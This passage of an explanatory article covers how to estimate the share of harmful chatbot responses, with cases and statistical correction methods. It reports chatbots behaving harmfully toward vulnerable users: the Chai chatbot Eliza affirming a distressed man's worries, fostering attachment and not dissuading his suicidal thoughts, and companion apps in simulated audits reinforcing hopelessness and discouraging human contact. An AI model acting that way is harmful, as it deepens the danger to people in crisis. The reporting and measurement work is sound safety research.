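For 5,657 of the conversations, the users had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier chat. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the judge rate these again with a profile of the user, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. For example, the judge had rated advice to do heavy compound exercises as very safe, but gave it the lowest score when the profile included the user's surgery on the small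 intestine.

Some of this increase could come from the instructions. In the second round, the judge was told to consider whether the user's age, habits, health and circumstances created extra risks, and was allowed to lower the score by a point for vulnerable users. The researchers reply that likelihood, severity and safeguards, whose scales had not changed, all moved towards greater risk. But the same judge gave those ratings after reading the same questions about the user, so the reply doesn't fully rule out an effect from the instructions.

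The share of conversations rated high-risk rose as OpenAI released newer models. In India, it rose from 10.9% for GPT-3.5 to 28.9% for GPT-5.1, and it rose in the other three countries too. The share was lower for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though this is based on few conversations. One possible reason is that newer models sustain longer conversations. Each conversation gets the score of its worst response, so a longer one is more likely to be rated high-risk even if its individual responses are just as safe.

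### The death of a Chai user in Belgium

A chatbot can also do harm while sounding affectionate. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an article in the Belgian newspaper La Libre, reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app. He had become very anxious about climate change and had made the chatbot, Eliza, his confidante.

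Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* summarises the chats that La Libre's journalists saw. Eliza almost always went along with the man's reasoning and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. It suggested that he loved it more than his wife and wrote, "We will live together, as one, in heaven." When he shared suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him.

That sentence contains no insult, obscenity or threat. A classifier trained to detect rude comments would probably give it a threat score near 0, as it would many other affectionate messages, but someone who had read the whole conversation would have seen the danger. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can write alarming responses to a vulnerable person in language that a toxicity classifier is not designed to detect.

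The man's widow is convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist agrees. Both knew him well, but the case does not prove that the chatbot caused his death, because nobody can observe what would have happened if he had never used the app. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* dates the first signs of trouble to about two years before his death. Its headline wrongly names ChatGPT. The article says that Eliza used GPT-J, the model from which Chai built the five chatbots in its experiment. The news reports don't say which version Eliza ran on, so none of the five safety scores can be applied to it.

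One death isn't enough to estimate a rate either. Irvine and colleagues wrote in the same year that Chai's app had millions of daily users. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever the app did. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it. News reports are also a biased sample, because journalists are much less likely to write about a user whom a chatbot talked out of a crisis than about one who died.

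The case shows that retention can mislead too. The man's widow compared the chatbot to a drug he could not live without. He was still using it after six weeks, so he would have counted as a satisfied user in a 30-day retention figure.

Eliza's founder told La Libre that the chatbot would now direct people with suicidal thoughts to prevention services. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later asked four companion services, including Chai, about their protections between July and September 2025. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reported that most of the services failed to refer users to appropriate support in chats about suicide or self-harm.

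### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

Only the company that runs a chatbot can usually search all of its conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of warning sign:

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
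| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is over a million people a week, as Çelebi (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*.

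These rates measure distress among users, not harmful responses, but they show how little failures in a crisis would lower an average score. If ChatGPT responded harmfully to all of the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, and safely to everything else, its safety score would still be about 99.95%, even with a perfect classifier.

The estimates are sensitive to detection errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its system has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and when real cases are rare, the false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.145% of users, almost three times the true share. OpenAI doesn't publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the figures. The true share could also be higher than the estimated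 0.15% if the detector misses many cases.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines in these areas. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell how common such responses still were. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

On more than 1,000 test conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes these tests as deliberately hard, so the 27% can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT's everyday responses on these topics were safe.

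In a separate check, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts would differ somewhat on what share of the same responses is harmful.

### Testing deployed chatbots with simulated users

Researchers without access to a company's logs can have a language model play a user in distress. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulated people with particular psychiatric vulnerabilities and rated their conversations with leading chatbots on 13 kinds of risk. The risk was highest when an otherwise supportive response reinforced the problem behind the user's vulnerability. This matches the Belgian case, where agreement and affection were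 more worrying than hostility.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots in 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. The study simulated six people, including a teenager and an older adult, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. GPT-5.4 then labelled any harmful behaviour in each response, such as agreeing with a hopeless belief, discouraging contact with other people or taking the place of professional care.

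The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. Among the general chatbots, Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4.

The count shows how often a chatbot repeated its mistakes within a conversation, which a yes-or-no verdict would hide. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each showed at least one harmful behaviour in almost half of their conversations, but most of those conversations contained only a few instances. Grok showed five or more instances in 65% to 100% of its conversations, depending on whether the simulated user was planning suicide or only thinking about it.

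Simulated conversations can't show how often real users receive such responses. The results also depend on GPT-5.4's judgement. Six experts reviewed the behaviour definitions and mostly agreed with them, but their agreement doesn't show how accurately GPT-5.4 applied the definitions.

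## Correcting the score with a human-labelled sample

A developer needs human labels to learn what share of a chatbot's responses people would call harmful, but people don't have to label every response. A few hundred or a few thousand labels can show how far the average threat score is from that share. Methods for using the labels differ in what they assume about the unlabelled responses. When harm is rare, some methods give worse estimates than using the labels alone, without the classifier.

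### Fitting a calibration curve

Wu and Resnick split the work into two phases. In the calibration phase, a researcher scores a whole collection of texts, then has people label a sample from across the range of scores. The researcher then fits a curve that gives the proportion of harmful texts at each score, much as Vidgen and colleagues did for election tweets. To get the harmful share of the whole collection, the researcher averages the curve's values for all the texts instead of their raw scores.

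Suppose a developer has 10,000 scored responses, can afford 600 labels and divides them equally among three bands of scores:

| Threat score | Responses | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 9,000 | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 45 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 800 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 40 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 200 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 91 | 165 |

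The estimated harmful share is 1.65%. Annotators read every high-scoring response but only one in 45 of the low-scoring ones, which causes no bias as long as the estimate weights each score band by its share of all responses. Without that weighting, dividing the 91 harmful responses by the 600 labelled would give 15%.

The lowest band is the main source of uncertainty, because the one harmful response found there counts as 45 in the estimate. If the annotators had found none there, the estimate would have been 1.2%. Neyman allocation, one of the sampling rules that Wu and Resnick suggest, gives more labels to bands that are large or have mixed labels. Here it would put about 420 of the 600 labels in the lowest band, but the developer would have to guess the proportion of harmful responses in each band beforehand.

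In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, 20% of the items were positive but the raw scores averaged 40%. After calibration with up to 2,000 labels, the average was 20.4%.

### Applying the curve to new responses

The classifier saves the most work in the second phase, extrapolation, when the researcher estimates the harmful share of a new collection, such as next month's responses, without any new labels. This works only if some property of the data has stayed the same, and Wu and Resnick compare two assumptions about which property that is.

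One assumption is that the calibration curve is stable, so a response with a score of 0.3 is as likely to be harmful as before. The researcher applies the old curve to the new scores and averages the results. The alternative assumption is that harmful and harmless responses each have the same distribution of scores as before. The researcher then looks for the mixture of the two distributions that best matches the new scores.

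Wu and Resnick tried both methods on simulated data, with a strong and a weak classifier:

| Classifier | What stayed the same | Old share | New share | Estimate from the old curve | Estimate from the old class distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Class distributions | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Weak | Class distributions | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Strong | Calibration curve | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
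| Weak | Calibration curve | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

With a weak classifier, the wrong assumption leads to very large errors. In the second row, the true share tripled but the estimate from the old curve hardly rose. A curve whose values run from 20% to 60%, for example, can never give an estimate outside that range. In the last row, the scores rose a lot although the true share barely changed. Harmful and harmless items had such similar scores that only an enormous change in the mixture could account for the rise. With the strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused an error of at most 7.4 points.

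Wu and Resnick then used Perspective to estimate what share of comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. Crowd workers labelled about 1,150 comments from each of three platforms, all from August 2021, with five workers per comment. To compare the platforms fairly, Wu and Resnick took equal numbers of comments about each story from each platform. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. Averages of the raw scores were far too high for all three.

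These percentages are less certain than their two decimal places imply. Wu and Resnick don't say which of the two methods produced them, and the choice of method affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X came out more toxic than Reddit under the assumption of a stable calibration curve, but less toxic under the assumption of stable class distributions.

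In May 2022, a change to Perspective suddenly gave many comments much lower scores, so Wu and Resnick fitted a second curve to the new scores of the same labelled comments. The estimates that relied on a stable curve changed little at the switch, while those that relied on stable class distributions fell sharply. Real toxicity is unlikely to have dropped that week on all three platforms, so the stable curve seems the better assumption for this task. Developers can run the same check by scoring their labelled responses with two classifiers and seeing which assumption makes the two classifiers' estimates agree.

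### The adjusted estimate

If the class distributions are stable, there is a shortcut that needs only averages. Let $a$ be the average threat score of harmless responses and $b$ that of harmful ones, both measured on labelled examples. The overall average is then $a(1-\pi) + b\pi$, and solving for the harmful share gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{mean} - a}{b - a}.$$

For the classifier whose average score is $0.18 + 0.64\,\pi$, $a$ is 0.18 and $b$ is 0.82. A mean of 0.1864 therefore gives an estimate for $\pi$ of $0.0064 / 0.64 = 1\%$, which is correct.

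Small errors in $a$ make the estimate badly wrong. If the developer had measured $a$ as 0.17, the estimate would be 2.5%, and with 0.19 it would be −0.6%, which is impossible. Errors in $b$ matter much less when harm is rare. Even if the developer had measured $b$ as 0.72, the estimate would be 1.2%.

Errors of 0.01 in $a$ are hard to avoid. Harmless responses in this example have scores of 0.1 or 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The average score of 1,000 harmless responses has a standard error of 0.0076, which leads to an error of about 1.2 percentage points in the estimated harmful share. The developer would need about 15,000 labelled harmless responses to reduce that error to 0.3 points.

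Epidemiologists call the adjusted count the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It is the same formula applied to yes-or-no verdicts, where $a$ is the false alarm rate and $b$ is the detection rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this estimator to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in the measured rates. In simulations with 200 human labels, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

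The correction doesn't help when the judge flags no failures. Zero divided by any detection rate is zero, so the corrected estimate is zero whether the judge detects 90% of failures or 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of chatbots that handle transactions, concludes that without independent human labels, a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

### Labelling random responses

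The simplest alternative is to label 1,000 random responses and leave the classifier out. If the harmful share is 1%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1{,}000}} = 0.0031,$$

or about 0.3 points, a quarter of the error that the adjusted estimate had with a similar number of labels. A developer who finds 10 harmful responses can report 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With three raters per response, doing this for five chatbots takes 15,000 ratings. That is a tenth of what it would take to rate all 50,000 responses that Lu and colleagues planned to score.

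If the annotators find no harmful responses, the harmful share may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the share $p$ at which a clean sample of $n$ responses would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If people read 1,000 responses and find none harmful, they can conclude only that the harmful share is probably below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.01%, they would have to read 30,000 responses and find none harmful.

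Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used alone. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both classes, their condition holds only if the harmful share is between 17% and 83%. If the harmful share is 1%, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time on both classes. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

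A classifier can still help by choosing which responses people read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. A post's chance of entering the sample rises with its number of views and its risk score. Pinterest corrects the estimate for this by weighting each sampled post in inverse proportion to that chance. In production, samples drawn with the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

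In this design, a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues weakened the classifier in a simulation, the interval became up to 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the score also makes the estimate less precise. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few low-scoring posts got very large weights.

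Pinterest has a language model label most of the sample, so the model's false alarms can still bias the result. The company therefore sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the classifier's average over all responses with its average error on a random labelled sample. Let $N$ be the number of scored responses and $m$ the number of labelled ones, and let $h(y_j)$ be 1 if people call response $j$ harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

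$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(y_n) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(h(y_j) - g(y_j)\bigr).$$

Suppose the average threat score of all responses is 0.1864. In a random sample of 1,000, the average score is 0.190 and people call 12 responses harmful. The correction is $0.012 - 0.190 = -0.178$, and the estimated share of harmful responses is $0.1864 - 0.178 = 0.84\%$. Over many samples, the estimate's errors average out to zero, however bad the classifier is.

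Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. With 10,000 scored responses and 1,000 labels, the standard error in this example is 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by starting from the labels and giving the scores an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{h}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

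The bars stand for averages. In the example, the labelled responses had slightly higher threat scores than the full set, so they probably include a slightly larger share of harmful ones. The formula therefore lowers the estimate a little. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original method, and a $\lambda$ of 0 leaves out the classifier. The best value here is about 0.1, which gives an estimate of 1.16%.

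With tuning, the standard error is only about 3% smaller than with the labels alone, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time provides little information about a harm this rare. If the classifier were right 99% of the time and the unlabelled set were very large, the variance would fall by almost half, about the same reduction as from doubling the number of labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the adjusted count when verdicts are yes-or-no and samples are large. It also proves that no method can beat the tuned version without further assumptions. With more detailed scores, the best method first converts each score into the probability that people would call the response harmful, as a calibration curve does.

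Lee and colleagues defend the adjusted count because it can reuse old labels. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same population as the responses. On the balanced data used to fit the example classifier, the average score and the average label are both 0.5, so a correction computed from that data would be zero and the estimate would stay at 18.64%. The adjusted count would still work if the judge's error rates had not changed.

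Other recent methods are designed to make better use of each human label. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the labelled data. This adds a little bias but reduces noise, and the version that groups responses by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets researchers check the confidence interval after every label and stop labelling when it is narrow enough. Estimating the share of misinformation in a set of headlines took 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the next best method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the reduction may not hold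 for rare harms.

### Comparing two chatbots

Applying the same correction to two chatbots can make the comparison between them worse. In the earlier example, chatbot A had 2% harmful responses and an average threat score of 0.193, while chatbot B, which wrote more about wars and overdoses, had 1% and 0.226. If the developer measures $a = 0.18$ and $b = 0.82$ on A and uses them for both, the adjusted estimates are 2% for A and 7.2% for B. The raw scores already wrongly placed B above A by 3.3 points, and the correction widens that gap to 5.2 points.

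Yeste and Rosso found the same problem when they compared human values in party manifestos and news, where each value appeared in only about 3% of sentences on average. Adjusted counts and related methods exaggerated the differences between the two by factors of 2.6 to 3.9. The experts found a gap of 10.2 points in concern for equality and justice ("Universalism: concern" in the theory), but adjusted counts gave 30.4. The classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without this value but only 2.8% of the news sentences without it, and applying the same correction to both ignores that difference.

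Averages of calibrated probabilities matched the experts' totals for the whole collection, but that didn't make their comparisons accurate. They shrank the same differences to about two-thirds of their true size, and they showed a significant difference for five of the ten values on which the experts' labels showed none.

The correction worked best when each group had its own labels. Yeste and Rosso also compared texts from nine languages. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each language found 86% of the clear differences, while counts found 49%. About 22 labelled documents per language, or some 630 sentences, were enough for it to beat counts on those differences, but with only about six documents per language, counts did better.

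Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can mislead with LLM judges. He compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
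|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjusted, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Adjusted, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction moved a wrong estimate further from the truth, and its interval excluded the true value. Using separate error rates corrected this overconfidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. Only the prediction-powered method got the direction of the difference right, and it still overstated the lead. These were tests of knowledge, so the errors may not be the same size in tests of safety.

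A developer who compares two chatbots should label random responses from both. If the budget allows only one labelled set, the developer can at least check whether a few dozen harmless responses from the other chatbot get threat scores similar to those of the first chatbot's harmless responses. A check this small can reveal large differences, but not the small ones that matter when harm is rare.

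### Harm that the labels miss

All these methods estimate what share of responses the annotators would label harmful, so none can correct mistakes in the labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful in context, but annotators who see only the responses recognise 10 of them. Every method will then be estimating 1% instead of 5%, and more labels will reduce the random error but not this bias. The same happens if the definition of harm covers rudeness but not dangerous advice, or if harm builds up over a month and annotators see only one evening's conversation.

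Collecting more labels doesn't settle disagreements between annotators either. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator labelled 15.3% of 1,050 prompt-response pairs as harmful, and another labelled 9.8% of the same pairs that way. A developer who collected many labels from only one of these annotators would get a narrow interval around that person's standard.

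Developers can reduce these problems before collecting any labels. They can write a definition that covers the harms they care about, show annotators the conversation and any relevant facts about the user, and ask experts to judge medical or legal advice. For harm that builds up gradually, annotators need to label whole conversations or users' histories instead of single responses.

### What to report with a safety score

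Fiedler gives a checklist for reports that use LLM judges, and most of it applies to any classifier. Readers need the following information to interpret a safety score:

- where the prompts and responses came from, when, and how the developer sampled them
- the classifier's version, the date of scoring, the category it scored and how much of the conversation it received
- whether the figure is a raw average, a threshold rate with a stated cutoff, or a corrected estimate, and which correction the developer used
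- how many responses people labelled, how the developer chose them and which chatbot wrote them
- who the annotators were, what definition they used, what context they saw and how often they agreed
- the average threat scores of harmless and harmful responses, or the false alarm and detection rates, with intervals and separately for each chatbot in a comparison
- a confidence interval for the final figure that includes the uncertainty from the human labels as well as from the sample of responses

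For a single chatbot, a developer could report much of this in a few sentences: "We drew 1,000 responses at random from our March conversations. Three annotators read each response with the full conversation, and 10 responses were judged harmful under the attached policy by at least two annotators. We estimate that 1.0% of responses were harmful (95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%). The average threat score of the same 1,000 responses was 0.19."
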